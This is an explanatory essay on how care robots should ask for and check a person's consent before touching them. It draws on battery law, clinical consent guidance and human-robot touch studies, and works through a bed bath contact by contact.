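# How robots should ask for and check consent before touching people

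## What consent to touch means and why it applies to robots

Consent to touch is the permission a person gives for someone else to touch them. Medicine and law have long had rules about it, because nurses, doctors and care workers can hardly do their jobs without touching people. Engineers are now building robots to do some of the same work, such as wiping skin, lifting limbs and steadying people as they walk. Nobody wrote these rules for robots, but they mostly concern the person being touched, and they apply to robots with fewer changes than one might expect.

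Suppose a care-home robot is about to wash the left forearm of a woman who is in bed after a hip operation. This is robot-initiated touch, meaning that the robot moves to her body. Chen, King and colleagues (2013) studied a similar situation in *An Investigation of Responses to Robot-Initiated Touch in a Nursing Context*, where a robotic nurse touched and wiped the forearms of 56 people. In *Mapping Embodied Affective Touch Strategies on a Humanoid Robot* (2026), by contrast, 32 people touched the iCub humanoid. The wash is also instrumental touch, meaning that a task requires the contact. If the robot patted her hand afterwards to comfort her, that would be affective touch, which no physical task requires.

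A patient can consent to a robot washing her arms in several ways. She gives express consent by saying "go ahead" or by using a signal that she and her carers have agreed means the same thing. She gives implied consent when her conduct shows she is willing, such as when she holds out her arm. Standing consent is advance permission for a defined kind of recurring contact, which she can withdraw at any time. For example, she may tell the staff on Monday that the robot can wash her arms every morning. Presumed consent means acting without an answer because she would very probably agree if there were time to ask, so it does not apply to an ordinary wash, when there is plenty of time to ask. Each form of consent has a scope: the action, the part of the body, who or what does the touching, when, and on what conditions. Consent to washing her left forearm this morning does not cover washing her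 shoulder, or washing the forearm again tomorrow.

Several things can then go wrong. The woman may be confused after the anaesthetic and lack capacity, the ability to understand, weigh and communicate this decision now. Her smile or flinch still matters as assent or dissent, but neither is legally valid consent. She may also agree and then withdraw her consent by pulling her arm back mid-wipe, so the robot needs a safe state to stop in that doesn't leave her arm trapped or unsupported. Finally, the robot may misread her. It makes a false acceptance if it takes her refusal or silence for a yes, and a false refusal if it takes her yes for a no, in which case she has to repeat herself or go unwashed.

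### A wrong without an injury

Suppose she refuses and the robot washes her anyway, gently, with warm water. She comes to no harm, but she still has a legal complaint. English law calls the wrong battery, which means applying unlawful force to another person, intentionally or recklessly. Courts count even the lightest contact as force. *Kevin Marland v Director of Public Prosecutions* (Steyn, 2023), a High Court judgment on an assault conviction, takes from the leading case, *Collins v Wilcock* (1984), the rule that "any touching of another person, however slight, may amount to a battery". The touch need not be hostile either, as the Court of Appeal confirmed in *R v Price* (2024, reproduced in part on judges-juges.ca). An accidental touch does not count, since nobody meant it.

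Such a broad rule needs an exception, and the judges in *Collins v Wilcock* described one for everyday contact, such as jostling in a supermarket, shaking hands at a party, or tapping someone's sleeve to get their attention. The exception does not cover restraining a person. A delivery robot that brushes past a visitor in a crowded corridor therefore probably raises no issue of battery, but washing someone's arm or taking hold of them to steer them is a different kind of contact.

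Good intentions are not a substitute for consent. Kevin Marland took his partner by both shoulders to get her to his car, six feet away, because she was drunk and walking along a road in the dark. He knew she did not want him to. His barrister argued that the law could still imply her consent because his conduct met generally acceptable standards. Steyn disagreed, holding that consent cannot be implied when the toucher knows of an actual refusal. There may be exceptions, such as stopping someone from jumping off a high building, but she thought a defendant would then be more likely to plead defence of another person. This is the most useful part of the judgment for care robots, because it means that a resident with capacity can refuse a wash even when she badly needs one.

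American law reaches much the same conclusion through the idea of dignity. The American Law Institute is a body of judges, lawyers and scholars that summarises American common law in volumes called Restatements. Its draft definition of offensive contact is contact that offends "a reasonable sense of personal dignity" (American Law Institute, 2015). The drafters added that a person needs consent even when they honestly believe the touch will greatly benefit the other person. They also treated consent as limited to a kind of contact, so someone who agrees to a hug has not agreed to a tackle.

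The drafting dispute over unusual sensitivities matters for robots because some people accept a nurse's touch but recoil from a machine's, which others may find odd. Under the 2015 draft, an actor would have been liable for a contact they knew the other person would find highly offensive, however unusual the feeling, unless respecting it would be unduly burdensome or against public policy. Members backed this only after a very close vote, and the table of contents of a later American Law Institute draft lists a narrower rule, which depends on whether the actor's primary purpose was to cause such offence. The finished volume appeared in April 2026, according to the American Law Institute's *Intentional Torts to Persons Is Now Available* (2026). A care home rarely sends a robot to someone's bedside to offend them, so the narrower rule gives little protection to people who simply dislike being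 touched by robots. But I doubt this would help the care home much once the person has refused, because most people would be offended at being washed against their will, whether by a person or a robot.

A robot cannot commit battery. *Robot Ipsa Loquitur* (2019) opens with an American appeals judge's 1984 remark that "robots cannot be sued", though the judge meant only that nobody can sue a robot like a person. The claim is against the people and companies behind the robot, and a court would have to look for their intention, too. Someone who sets a robot to wash a resident's arm intends that contact about as clearly as if they held the cloth. If the robot's software selected a contact that no human foresaw, it is harder to treat as battery and may end up as a negligence claim.

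### What makes a yes count

The Department of Health's *Reference guide to consent for examination or treatment* (2009) set out the English consent rules for health staff. The rules cover everything from major surgery to help with dressing, so they also cover a wash in bed. Consent is valid if the person has capacity, gives it voluntarily and has enough information. The person can withdraw it at any time, including halfway through. Going along with something without knowing what it involves is not consent.

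How much information is enough depends on the legal claim. To rule out battery, the woman must understand the nature and purpose of the contact. If the staff explain those but leave out a relevant risk, and she then comes to harm, the claim is in negligence. (English law on which risks to disclose has moved on since 2009, so the guide is out of date on that point.)

The guide's rules for students offer a useful comparison for robots. A student who takes a blood sample that the patient needs does not change the nature or purpose of the procedure, and the law does not require anyone to tell the patient that a student is doing it, although good practice does. A student who examines a patient purely to learn must say so and ask for consent. By the same reasoning, a robot that wipes a person's arm mainly to collect training data needs consent for that purpose as well as for the wash. It is doubtful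 that a care home could treat a robot like a student giving needed care and leave it unmentioned. A person who agrees to a wash ordinarily pictures a human hand, and a robot is different enough that she should be told first.

In a care home, it is hard to ensure that consent is voluntary. The Department of Health warned about pressure from relatives and staff, and about threats to withdraw privileges. A resident who is told "it's the robot now or nobody until this evening" has not exactly been threatened, but she has little choice. A signed form is only evidence of consent, and it does not make consent valid if the person lacked capacity, information or a free choice.

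### The forms consent can take

*When Exceptions are the Norm* (Sarathy, Arnold and Scheutz, 2019) brought the legal categories into robotics. The categories come from the law of intentional torts, the part of civil law that deals with deliberate wrongs such as battery, and the paper illustrates them mostly with waiters, nurses and taxi drivers. The cases below apply them to bedside care.

Actual consent is a state of mind, the person's own willingness to be touched, and the other kinds of consent fall short of that standard. Her words and gestures are evidence of her willingness. She may express it by saying "you can wash my arm" or, less directly, "this arm is still sticky", which a listener has to interpret as a request. An observer may also infer it from her conduct, such as rolling up her sleeve and holding out her arm to the cloth. This inferred consent is the same as implied consent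 in the narrow sense. Courts have also used "implied consent" for several other situations, including emergencies, and a 2019 draft of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Torts* recommended naming the specific kind each time.

Consent is apparent when a person is unwilling to be touched but the actor reasonably believes they are willing. For example, a new resident watches the robot approach, says nothing and leaves her arm on the blanket, as the last three residents did. She hates being touched, but nothing in her behaviour or her notes shows it. Sarathy and colleagues hold that apparent consent permits the act without making it right. If the robot's records showed her aversion, the belief would be unreasonable and the defence would fail.

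Apparent consent is especially important for robots. A robot cannot observe a person's state of mind, so it cannot tell apparent consent from actual consent, and the test is whether the belief in consent was reasonable. English criminal law is more lenient, since even an honest but unreasonable belief in consent can defeat a charge of battery. It is unclear whose belief a court would examine if a classifier judged that the person had consented.

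Consent is presumed when the actor knows that the person has not agreed but reasonably believes she would if asked. For example, a robot presumes consent when it catches a woman by the arm as she starts to slide off a mattress. Presumed consent usually applies in emergencies, though it also covers tapping a stranger on the shoulder to ask for directions. It requires strong justification, and a designer who let a robot presume consent to washing because most residents like being clean would be misusing the idea.

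Constructive consent applies even when the person objects. Sarathy and colleagues give the example of a police officer who makes a driver wait at the scene of an accident. Similarly, a robot might block a resident's wheelchair from entering a smoke-filled corridor while he demands to be let through. Stopping him may be justified, but he has not consented. The American Law Institute advised courts to drop the category and use the actual justification, such as necessity or self-defence. Robot designers should do the same, if only because a log entry reading "consent: constructive" would hide the resident's refusal.

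The last case is reluctant consent. The woman says "if you must", turns her face to the wall and stiffens. That may well be enough in law. Sarathy and colleagues give the example of a taxi passenger who sits silently through a route that brings back a past trauma. They argue that the driver ought to notice and look for an alternative. Similarly, the robot should offer a human carer or a later time.

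### More than a stored preference

Recording what a person likes and acting on it doesn't establish whether a robot has permission to touch them. Some research takes roughly this approach to the manner of contact. *PrioriTouch* (2025), for instance, concerns a robot that adapts to users' preferences about contact along its whole arm. Such work is valuable because a robot that has permission still needs to know how to touch well.

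Sarathy and colleagues discuss research on how robots should approach people, which finds that people on average prefer an approach from the front. This preference data alone cannot explain why a shove from behind is welcome if it gets someone out of the way of a car. Consent also depends on conditions, roles and who is present, and people can revoke it at any time. Sarathy and colleagues add that robots affect many people who are not their users and never configured them, and that people expect robots to behave more like persons than like washing machines, regardless of disclaimers.

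Preferring a kind of touch is different from consenting to it. A person may dislike injections but agree to one, or love having her hair washed but not want it done this morning. A stored profile of her preferences is evidence of what she will probably say. It counts as permission only if she gave it as permission for a defined kind of contact, and she can still stop that contact.

But an automatic blood pressure cuff squeezes a hospital patient's arm at intervals all night, and nobody thinks it should ask each time. If a robot is also a tool, asking before every touch seems an empty gesture. Some evidence supports the tool view. *Hey, robot! An investigation of getting robot's attention through touch* (2022) describes a study in which people watched videos of a hand being touched, and rated the touch of a Nao robot's hand as not significantly more pleasant than that of a mannequin's hand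 or a plastic tube. Arnold and Scheutz worry about robot touch but also favour the comparison with tools. In *The Tactile Ethics of Soft Robotics*, they want designers to model closeness to a robot on the bond with a familiar tool, so that people do not mistake it for a relationship.

The objection is right about how often a robot should ask, and Sarathy and colleagues themselves say that an elder-care robot should not need approval for every motor movement. But the cuff also requires consent. When the patient agreed to have the nurse wrap it round her arm, she gave standing consent to one action, in one place, by a device she can see and usually pull off. A washing robot can reach most of her body and chooses where to go next, so she knows much less about what will happen when she agrees once at the start. People also respond to what they think a robot intends, which is not an issue with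 a cuff. Chen and colleagues found that people responded more favourably when they believed the robot meant to clean their arm than when they believed it meant to comfort them, although the robot moved in the same way.

The legal argument is stronger than the psychological one. The law of battery protects the person touched, and her right is the same whether a hand, a stick or a robot arm makes the contact. This argument does not require robots to have legal status, and Sarathy and colleagues do not ask for it. A person who agrees to be touched by a robot gives her consent, through the robot, to the people who deploy it.

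### Safety and data are separate questions

Consent and safety are separate problems, and fixing one does not fix the other. A robot can stay within every force limit and still touch someone who refused, or have a person's full consent and still bruise them. Charlie Kemp, one of the researchers on the forearm-wiping experiment, told Georgia Tech that robotics had concentrated on making robots safe and effective, and that this is "not going to be enough" without attention to how people interpret a robot's intentions.

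Tests still mostly measure the physical side of touch. *A Physics-Consistent Benchmark for Contact-Rich Human-Robot Interaction in Assistive Care* (2026) improves on older tests of bathing robots by scoring the quality of the contact as well as whether the robot completes the task. It uses a simulated person with soft tissue whose limbs move when the robot pushes them. This is real progress on safety and comfort, but the simulated person responds passively and so cannot refuse to be touched.

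Data collection raises a third question. A washing robot probably needs cameras and touch sensors near an undressed person, who may accept the wash but object to being filmed. The Department of Health guide requires separate consent for recordings, with an explanation of their purpose and possible future use, but it does not cover the use of personal information. People may also mistake acceptance of a privacy notice at set-up for permission to touch. *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports Lintvedt's finding that research on human-robot interaction has confused informational and physical privacy. A robot that touches people needs at least two separate answers on file, one about touch and one about data, and people who refuse the camera should still be able to have a wash.

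### Robots that touch people in late 2026

Most of the robots closest to everyday use work in elder care. 凤凰网's *护理机器人首次独立把“老人”抱上轮椅，2030年还能换尿布，赛博养老有着落了？* (2026) describes two humanoids, Tianshu and Tianji, made by a Shenzhen company for older people who cannot look after themselves. They are meant to help with toileting, bathing, feeding, dressing, walking and transfers. Similar products are on trial in care homes and community centres. *智能机器人进入如厕照护现场 杭州养老机构试水“有尊严的照护”* (韩, 2026) reports from Hangzhou on a bedside toileting robot that went on sale on 24 November. The manufacturer says it saves up to 138 minutes of care work a day for someone who needs help with every toilet visit. A person still does the most delicate touching for one user, a woman in her nineties whose daughter helps her up and onto the device.

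Robot-assisted bathing is at an earlier stage. In *High Fidelity Capture, Reconstruction, and Transfer of Human Demonstrations for Robot-Assisted Bathing*, Lakshmipathy and Pollard (2026) recorded trained clinicians washing people and used the data to control a soft robotic hand, which then washed a mannequin. They judge that current systems still lack the safety and reliability for sustained contact with people. *Manip4Care* (2025) addresses moving a person's limbs, which both bathing and dressing require. Exoskeletons, which support a wearer's own movement, are more like the cuff, because the person straps in once and the contact then continues. Robots for massage or drawing blood would need more specific and careful consent, to pressure on particular muscles or to a needle. Walking guidance has been tested with human volunteers, and the healthy older adults in *Effects of Robotic Touch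 on Older Users During Walking Guidance* (2026) knew that they could withdraw at any time.

In *Into My Arms*, Miller, Almheiri and colleagues (2026) had the humanoid robot AIREC lift a medical mannequin, 155 cm tall and weighing 15 kg, from a bed, carry it to a wheelchair and set it down with no human help during the run. Holding a 50 kg person would take about 375 newton-metres of torque at each shoulder, but the robot's motors are rated at 220. The robot also replayed a movement learned in simulation without adjusting to what the mannequin did, and some attempts failed. Miller and colleagues name motor strength and safety as the two remaining barriers to lifting people. Consent belongs on that list too, because a robot that replays a fixed movement cannot respond if the person it is holding asks it to stop.

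Home humanoids are the least settled case. ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (June 2026) called the helpful, lifelike home robot "still mostly a pipe dream", but said some developers are getting closer. Homes have no ward nurse to explain the robot or notice when someone flinches, and the robot may encounter visitors and children who never agreed to be touched.

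## Deciding which contacts need an explicit yes

A bed bath involves dozens of touches, too many for the robot to ask about each one and too varied for a single question at the start to cover. Someone therefore has to go through the task beforehand and decide how the robot will get permission for each contact.

The robot can handle consent for a contact in four ways. It can ask each time, meaning once per contact per session, so one question covers all the strokes of the cloth on a forearm. It can rely on implied consent, or on standing consent that the person gave earlier. In an emergency, it can presume consent and act without asking. If the person has refused a contact, none of these options applies, and the robot removes that contact from its plan until the person changes their mind.

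### Listing the contacts

For a bath, the list of contacts that need an explicit yes will be too short if it includes only the skin to be cleaned, because the robot also touches people in other places on the way. *PrioriTouch* describes a robot that reaches over someone to wipe their upper arm while its own arm presses on their torso and shoulder. A person who agrees to have their upper arm washed has not agreed to that pressure. In a simulated bath, the planned path brought the robot's arm against seven regions of the body.

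The list should therefore cover every part of the robot that may touch her, every grip it needs to lift or turn her, and any contact that happens when something goes wrong, such as grabbing her leg if it slips. It should also include uncovering her, because many people mind that as much as being touched, even if the robot folds back the blanket without touching their skin. Public Health Wales' *Consent to Examination or Treatment Policy* (2026) notes that members of some faiths may accept an examination only from someone of the same sex. Staff can't guess whether such a patient would prefer a robot to a male nurse, so they have to ask her.

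Sarathy and colleagues suggest that joint angles and single motor movements are too small to need consent, while swinging an arm or picking something up may be about the right size for a consent request. For touch, a workable rule is to start a new line whenever the body part, the action, the purpose or the part of the robot making contact changes. But wiping a forearm and drying it can still share a line if the robot mentions both. Holding her wrist still during the wipe needs its own line because it restrains her.

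The need for consent can also arise partway through a movement. Sarathy and colleagues imagine two people sharing a library table, one of whom keeps pushing books across it. He needs no permission until the books cross the middle. A cloth moving up someone's arm crosses a similar line somewhere near the armpit, and the list should define that line so the software can stop there.

### Six criteria

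For each contact, the designer considers how intimate the body part is, whether the task requires the touch, how much force it takes, how easily the robot can undo it, how new it is to the person, and whether they can easily move away.

The best available evidence on body parts is the *PrioriTouch* survey of 98 people aged 32 to 77, half of whom reported a disability. Respondents looked at a sketch of a soft, human-shaped home robot and marked on a 37-region body map where they would be comfortable being touched by it for physical help, in an emergency and as a gesture of sympathy. They chose arms and hands most often, 779 times in all, and the upper and lower back mainly for heavier support. Very few chose the buttocks or genitals for any purpose, even in an emergency. These results are good enough for setting defaults, but the respondents were imagining the robot, and an average doesn't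 show whether a particular person hates having her back touched. The survey also left out fingers and toes, on the grounds that assistance usually involves larger areas, although a robot giving a bath has to touch them.

People find a robot's touch much more appropriate when the task requires it. Mazursky, DeVoe and Sebo (2022), in *Physical Touch from a Robot Caregiver*, showed 163 people in the United States videos of a robot with a young male patient. Some participants saw versions with touch. In one video, the robot held his wrist for ten seconds while taking his temperature through its fingers, and in the other it patted his arm in response to his worry about migraines. On a nine-point scale, they rated the wrist hold 7.32 for appropriateness and the pat 4.50. Several participants called the pat "creepy".

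There are two reasons to be careful with this result. The participants only watched videos, and their average age was about 30, much younger than most people who need help with washing. The videos also differed in whether the robot asked first. Before taking the patient's temperature, it explained what it would do and asked him to extend his arm, but it patted him without asking. Part of the gap may therefore reflect the asking rather than the purpose of the touch. Either way, a robot should ask before giving a comforting touch. The study gives no reason to ban such touches, since participants who saw the humanoid Nao touch the patient rated it as warmer and less discomforting than those who saw it not touch him. Touch made no such difference for Stretch, a more mechanical-looking robot.

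Gentle contacts are usually easier to undo than forceful ones, but not always. A robot can lift a cloth off an arm instantly, but it cannot simply let go of a patient it has half turned onto her side. Nor can it put back a beard it has shaved off, even if it shaved gently. If a contact is hard to undo, the robot should ask right before the point where stopping becomes difficult.

A robot should ask before touching someone in a new way, even if the contact is trivial, because someone who has never felt a robot wipe her arm does not really know what she is agreeing to. It should ask again if a familiar contact changes, for example after a software update that alters how it moves. Public Health Wales similarly requires staff to check a signed consent again before a procedure, particularly when a lot of time has passed, the patient's condition has changed, new information has emerged or a different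 clinician has taken over. The policy also requires written consent when a company representative attends a procedure, for example to help staff use equipment for the first time. A care home should likewise get written consent if it invites the manufacturer's engineer to watch the robot's first baths.

The last criterion, being able to move away, limits the damage when the designer misjudges the others. A woman who can pull her arm back will quickly correct a mistaken guess. If she cannot move her leg after a hip operation, she depends entirely on the robot detecting her objection. The same wipe on the same shin may need a question for one resident and not for her neighbour, or for the same resident on one day but not another. A manufacturer can supply defaults, but someone who knows the resident has to adjust them.

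Letting any one of the six criteria trigger a request for consent is safer than adding them up into a score, which would rate a gentle, necessary and easily stopped wipe of someone's genitals as low risk. By default, the robot should ask each time if the contact is intimate, unnecessary for the task, forceful, hard to undo, new or hard to escape. If none of these applies and the person has an obvious way of showing willingness, implied consent is enough. Standing consent, by contrast, is the person's choice. She can take a contact off the "ask each time" list once she has experienced it and is tired of the question.

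A person should not be able to remove every contact from the list of those that need an explicit yes. Before lifting someone's leg, the robot also needs to know that the person is ready, and a yes given last Monday doesn't show that they are ready now.

### When a held-out arm is enough

Courts accepted implied consent to bodily contact long before hospitals wrote policies about it. In *O'Brien v. Cunard S.S. Co* (1891), decided by the Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts, Mary O'Brien sued a shipping company because its surgeon had vaccinated her on a voyage from Queenstown, Ireland, to Boston. She had waited below deck in a line of about 200 women, where she watched the surgeon examine arms and vaccinate the women who had no mark. She understood from the talk around her what was happening. When her turn came, she told him she had been vaccinated before but had no mark, then held up her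 arm. She never said she did not want the vaccination, and she later used the certificate he gave her to avoid quarantine.

The court found no assault. The surgeon could judge whether the woman consented only by "her overt acts and the manifestations of her feelings", whatever she privately felt. Sarathy and colleagues adapt the case into one of their examples of apparent consent.

But O'Brien's choice was not very free. Passengers without a certificate faced detention or vaccination by the port physician, and the Irish Echo adds that he charged twenty-five cents, which mattered to poor passengers. Her remark about the earlier vaccination also sounds at least partly like an objection. She did not hear the surgeon explain anything to any of the women. The judgment shows what was enough to defeat an assault claim in 1891, but a care robot should meet a higher standard.

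Modern clinical guidance still accepts a held-out arm as consent. UHNM (2021), an English hospital trust, uses a patient holding out an arm for a blood pressure reading as its example of non-verbal consent, and Public Health Wales does the same for a pulse. *Decision making and consent*, from the GMC, which regulates British doctors, explains that for a quick examination that is minimally invasive or non-invasive, a doctor can reasonably believe that someone who has come for a consultation wants a diagnosis. Even then, doctors should explain what they are going to do and why, make clear that the patient can say no, and watch for signs of confusion or unhappiness.

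Public Health Wales warns staff not to treat a patient's presence at a walk-in clinic as consent to a particular treatment, or to assume she consents because she is in a hospital bed. Personal care and blood samples do not usually need written consent, but its policy advises getting it when the procedure particularly concerns the patient, for example because she has refused similar care before or become very distressed by it. So a care home that knows a resident once screamed during a wash should not let a robot start washing her just because her arm is within reach.

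Under these rules, a robot can treat consent as implied only if the person knows what it is about to do and then does something that makes sense mainly as an invitation to do it. Holding out an arm towards the cloth counts, but silence or an arm already lying on the blanket does not. Many of the people who most need care robots cannot lift an arm to make this gesture. For them, implied consent is rarely available, and the robot has to ask in a way they can answer.

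### Comfort limits and permission

*PrioriTouch* also shows what a robot can do with preferences once it has them. The system gives each body part a comfort limit, calculated as follows:

comfort limit = 0.7 × pain limit × (how often people chose this part ÷ how often they chose the most popular part)

For example, a hypothetical body part with a pain limit of 60 newtons that people chose half as often as the most popular part would have a comfort limit of 0.7 × 60 × 0.5, or 21 newtons. If the robot's arm touches several places at once, it may be unable to respect every limit and still follow its path. The robot therefore ranks the goals of following the path and keeping the force on each touched part below its limit. The controller satisfies the top goal first and pursues each lower goal only with movements that do not disturb the goals above it.

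The ranking changes when the person complains. If she says "my stomach hurts a bit", the software interprets this as a request for slightly less force on the abdomen. The robot adjusts the limit, retreats to a safe position and tests new rankings in a simulation of her and itself, resuming when it finds one that works. The simulation avoids repeated trials on her body, but she has to lie wet while it runs, which is a long wait. It took 52 seconds on average, falling to about 30 as the estimates of her preferences improved.

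Eight people then tried the system in a bed bath in which the robot wiped ground coffee off their arms and legs. Seven of them preferred it to a simpler method that reordered its goals according to which limits it had exceeded. However, on a five-point scale, the average ratings were close for comfort (4.82 against 4.65) and perceived safety (4.65 against 4.59), with a clearer gap in how well the robot did the task (3.06 against 2.53). None of the eight had a visible mobility limitation, and the researchers asked them to keep still. The results are encouraging about comfort among people who had already agreed to every contact, but the test could not show how the system would treat someone who objected to one.

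Setting the comfort limit for a body part to zero may not enforce a person's refusal to be touched there. The limit is one of several ranked goals, and if following the path ranks higher, the arm can still press on that body part. The robot has to apply the refusal earlier, when planning the path, by excluding any path that involves the contact. If every possible path involves it, the robot should leave that part of the task to a person.

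### Setting preferences in ordinary language

Standing consent requires the person to say in advance what she wants, which can be hard work. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (Shankar, Ding and Gao, 2026) compared three ways of asking 10 adults with partial or complete paralysis how an assistive robot should behave. The participants watched videos of a robot helping to prepare a meal. They filled in a questionnaire, chose between pairs of robot settings, and gave feedback in their own words by speech or text.

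Participants had completed about 41 of the 153 paired comparisons in a full set when the researchers stopped them after half an hour, and by then they were severely fatigued. The questionnaire took a little over four minutes and the free feedback a little over six, with answers of between 4 and 226 words. Participants found free feedback much less of a burden than the comparisons. It was also less mentally and physically demanding than the questionnaire, but average effort and frustration were slightly higher. Shankar and colleagues attribute these higher averages to one participant who had just done the comparisons.

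A large language model then turned the feedback into rules. It first sorted each person's comments using a standard framework from occupational therapy, and wrote down a default setting, any exceptions and the reason for each. One rule might be to keep a medium distance, but a larger one when approaching from the side, because the person finds side approaches uncomfortable. It then converted the rules into decision trees of yes/no questions. The system did this ten times, and a second model picked the version with the fewest structural faults. If every version had faults, the system stopped and asked for human review. Two experts confirmed that all 42 inferred preferences appeared in the final trees, and three occupational therapists judged the resulting behaviour safe and faithful to what people had said.

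The study's rules covered the robot's speed, how often it gave notifications and how far away it stayed, but not touch, and the study deliberately left out handovers and feeding. All the participants could communicate well. Still, saying "you can do my arms, but ask before you go near my neck" is a much more natural way to set up a bath than ticking boxes for 37 body regions. In *PrioriTouch*, too, ten of 11 people preferred describing discomfort in words to giving a number in newtons.

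Mistakes matter more when the rules concern touch. If the software wrongly infers that someone likes a slow robot, she waits longer for her plate, but if it wrongly infers that she no longer needs to be asked before the robot washes her chest, the robot may touch her without consent. The software may therefore add a question after a vague remark, but it should remove one only after reading the new rule back to her and getting a yes. It should never remove one because of her diagnosis.

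### Catching someone who is falling

If a man's knee gives way while a robot is walking beside him, the robot has no time to ask before catching him, because a fall from standing takes about a second. Presumed consent is meant for cases like this, and it can cover a rescue that does some harm. In one of Sarathy and colleagues' examples, a man who pushes a child out of traffic is not liable even though he breaks the child's arm.

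Urgency alone does not remove the need to ask. According to an MDU Journal article on the GMC guidance, doctors still need consent in an emergency if the patient is conscious, though they have less time to apply the guidance in detail. If a man is slowly sliding down in his chair, he can still answer, so the robot should ask, "Shall I hold you up?" The presumption of consent also ends when the danger does, so a robot that has caught him still needs his consent to carry him to bed.

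Sarathy and colleagues leave open whether designers should limit presumed consent to a few specifically designed behaviours. Designers of care robots should, because a general rule that the robot may touch people whenever it predicts harm would soon lead it to steer residents away from the stairs. Catching someone who falls should be on the contact list like any other contact, with a preferred place to hold. The *PrioriTouch* survey suggests the arms and back, although a robot will not always be able to choose where it holds.

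A resident may have said, "if I fall, don't let that thing grab me", perhaps because she has a fragile shoulder or hates the idea. If she had capacity when she said it, the robot can no longer rely on presumed consent. The care home might argue instead that the catch was necessary. The House of Lords (1989), then the highest court in the United Kingdom, relied on necessity in a case about sterilising a woman who could not consent, and this became the basis for treating adults who lack capacity. But Lord Goff, one of the judges, said that necessity does not justify acting against the known wishes of someone who is capable of forming them. Public Health Wales tells staff that an adult with capacity may refuse treatment even if she might die without it, and that treating her anyway could be a crime. Catching someone is not medical treatment, but it would be odd if a resident could refuse a blood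 transfusion but could not refuse to be caught by a robot.

However, Steyn left room for exceptions in the Marland case, and a resident who refused to be caught may have been thinking of a stumble on the carpet, not a fall from the top of the stairs. Before the robot walks beside her, staff should ask which falls she means, explain what could happen if it doesn't catch her, and make sure it can recognise her without looking anything up mid-fall. If she still refuses, the robot should do everything short of touching her, such as calling for help and moving out of the way so that she doesn't land on it.

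The care home can also decline to use the robot. Under the Welsh policy, a professional who genuinely believes that a procedure is unsafe under the conditions the patient has set does not have to carry it out, but must continue to provide other appropriate care. If a robot cannot safely help a woman walk unless it is allowed to catch her, a human carer should walk with her instead. If there is doubt about her capacity to consent, the staff have to consider her best interests.

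### How often to ask

The argument for asking often is that a robot that guesses wrong touches someone against her will, whereas an unnecessary question takes only a few seconds. Robots are also likely to be worse than an experienced nurse at noticing reluctance. Clinical practice tends to favor asking often too. Public Health Wales, for example, requires staff to check at each visit in a course of treatment that the patient still consents.

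But asking often also burdens the person, and Sarathy and colleagues warn that constant requests for approval might damage the interaction. The paired comparisons of robot settings in Shankar and colleagues' study give an idea of how repeated questions can affect people with severe impairments, though the study probably exaggerates the problem, because choosing between settings is harder than saying yes to a wash. Still, a tired person may well say yes just to make the questions stop, and then asking more often produces worse consent. The question itself can also be unwelcome. Sarathy and colleagues mention a hospital cleaner for whom it might be wrong even to ask about throwing away a patient's greeting cards. It would be much worse to ask a woman aloud about washing between her legs while her grandson is visiting.

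People disagree mainly about whether a robot should ask before ordinary contacts that have become familiar, such as washing the shoulders or lower legs on the tenth morning. Hardly anyone would defend asking before every stroke, or washing intimate areas without asking. Standing consent, given in advance, is the best solution for familiar contacts because it lets the person decide how often the robot asks. Public Health Wales's rules for children in hospital are a good model. Parents may consent in advance to routine procedures such as blood tests, and can name any that they want staff to ask about first. If they don't consent in advance, staff have to ask every time. Adults who use a care robot should get the same choice, with a short consent check at the start of each session.

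### One bed bath, contact by contact

The table below applies this to the woman recovering from a hip operation. She has capacity and can move her arms freely, but not her operated leg. The clinical staff have cleared her for the leg lift and the turn. No robot has washed her before. By the tenth bath she knows what each contact feels like, and she has given standing consent to those she no longer wants to be asked about separately. Each question about wiping also covers drying.

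At the first bath, the robot asks ten questions, or eleven if it has to reach across her stomach. At the tenth bath, it asks six, including one at the start to confirm the four contacts under standing consent.

| Contact | What decides it | First bath | Tenth bath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding the blanket back from her arms and shoulders | Exposes her | Ask | Standing consent |
| Wiping her hands and forearms | Gentle, and she can pull away, but new at first | Ask | Implied consent when she holds out an arm |
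| Resting the robot's arm on her stomach to reach her far side | Unnecessary if the robot can go round the bed, and hard for her to escape | Go round; ask if that is impossible | Go round; ask if that is impossible |
| Wiping her face | Close to her eyes and mouth, and she can do it herself | Offer her the cloth and ask before wiping | Offer her the cloth and ask before wiping |
| Wiping her neck and shoulders | New at first, and close to more sensitive areas | Ask | Standing consent, with a fixed boundary |
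| Wiping her breasts | Intimate | Ask, and offer a human carer | Ask, and offer a human carer |
| Wiping her lower legs and feet | She cannot move one leg away, but the robot can stop at once | Ask | Standing consent |
| Lifting her operated leg | Takes force, may hurt and is slow to undo | Ask just before lifting | Ask just before lifting |
| Rolling her onto her side | Takes force, and she depends on the robot's grip | Ask just before turning | Ask just before turning |
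| Wiping her back | She cannot see the robot | Ask | Standing consent, with a spoken warning |
| Wiping her genitals and buttocks | Intimate, and hard for her to escape | Ask, and offer a human carer | Ask, and offer a human carer |
| Patting her hand to comfort her | The task does not require it | Leave out unless she asks for it | Leave out unless she asks for it |
| Catching her if she starts to fall off the mattress | No time to ask | Act without asking, unless she has refused this | Act without asking, unless she has refused this |

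## Asking before contact

The woman recovering from her hip operation will hear at least ten questions during her first robot bath. A nurse can often ask with half a sentence and a glance, because the patient knows roughly what nurses do and can see where the nurse's hands are going. A robot can't rely on that, so its designer has to decide what each request says, when the robot makes it and how long the robot waits for a reply.

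### What to say

A request needs to tell the person what the robot will do, which part of the body it will touch, why, and how to refuse. Consent may not be legally valid unless the person understands both the action and its purpose. If the request doesn't name the body part, it's unclear what touching the person has agreed to. If it doesn't explain how to refuse, the person may not realise that they have a choice.

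The robot should name the action with a plain verb that describes one thing, such as "wipe", "lift" or "hold", because "help you" or "freshen you up" could describe almost anything. If it has to hold the person's wrist still while it wipes, it should mention both actions. It should also give the side and boundary of the body part, as in "your left arm, up to the elbow". The designer has to set that boundary in the software anyway, and the person has no other way to find out where it is.

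Each person needs a way to refuse that they can use. For most people, saying no is enough. Someone who can't speak needs a signal that she and the staff have already tried, such as closing her hand or pressing a switch, and the robot should remind her of it. She also needs to know what happens if she refuses, because it is hard to turn down a wash without knowing whether she will be offered another.

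Inflatable vests that squeeze autistic children to calm them can do so without anyone asking or warning the child first. Block, Seifi and colleagues (2021) point out in *In the Arms of a Robot* that another person can inflate such a vest remotely at any moment, so the child may not know that a squeeze is about to start, who is causing it or why.

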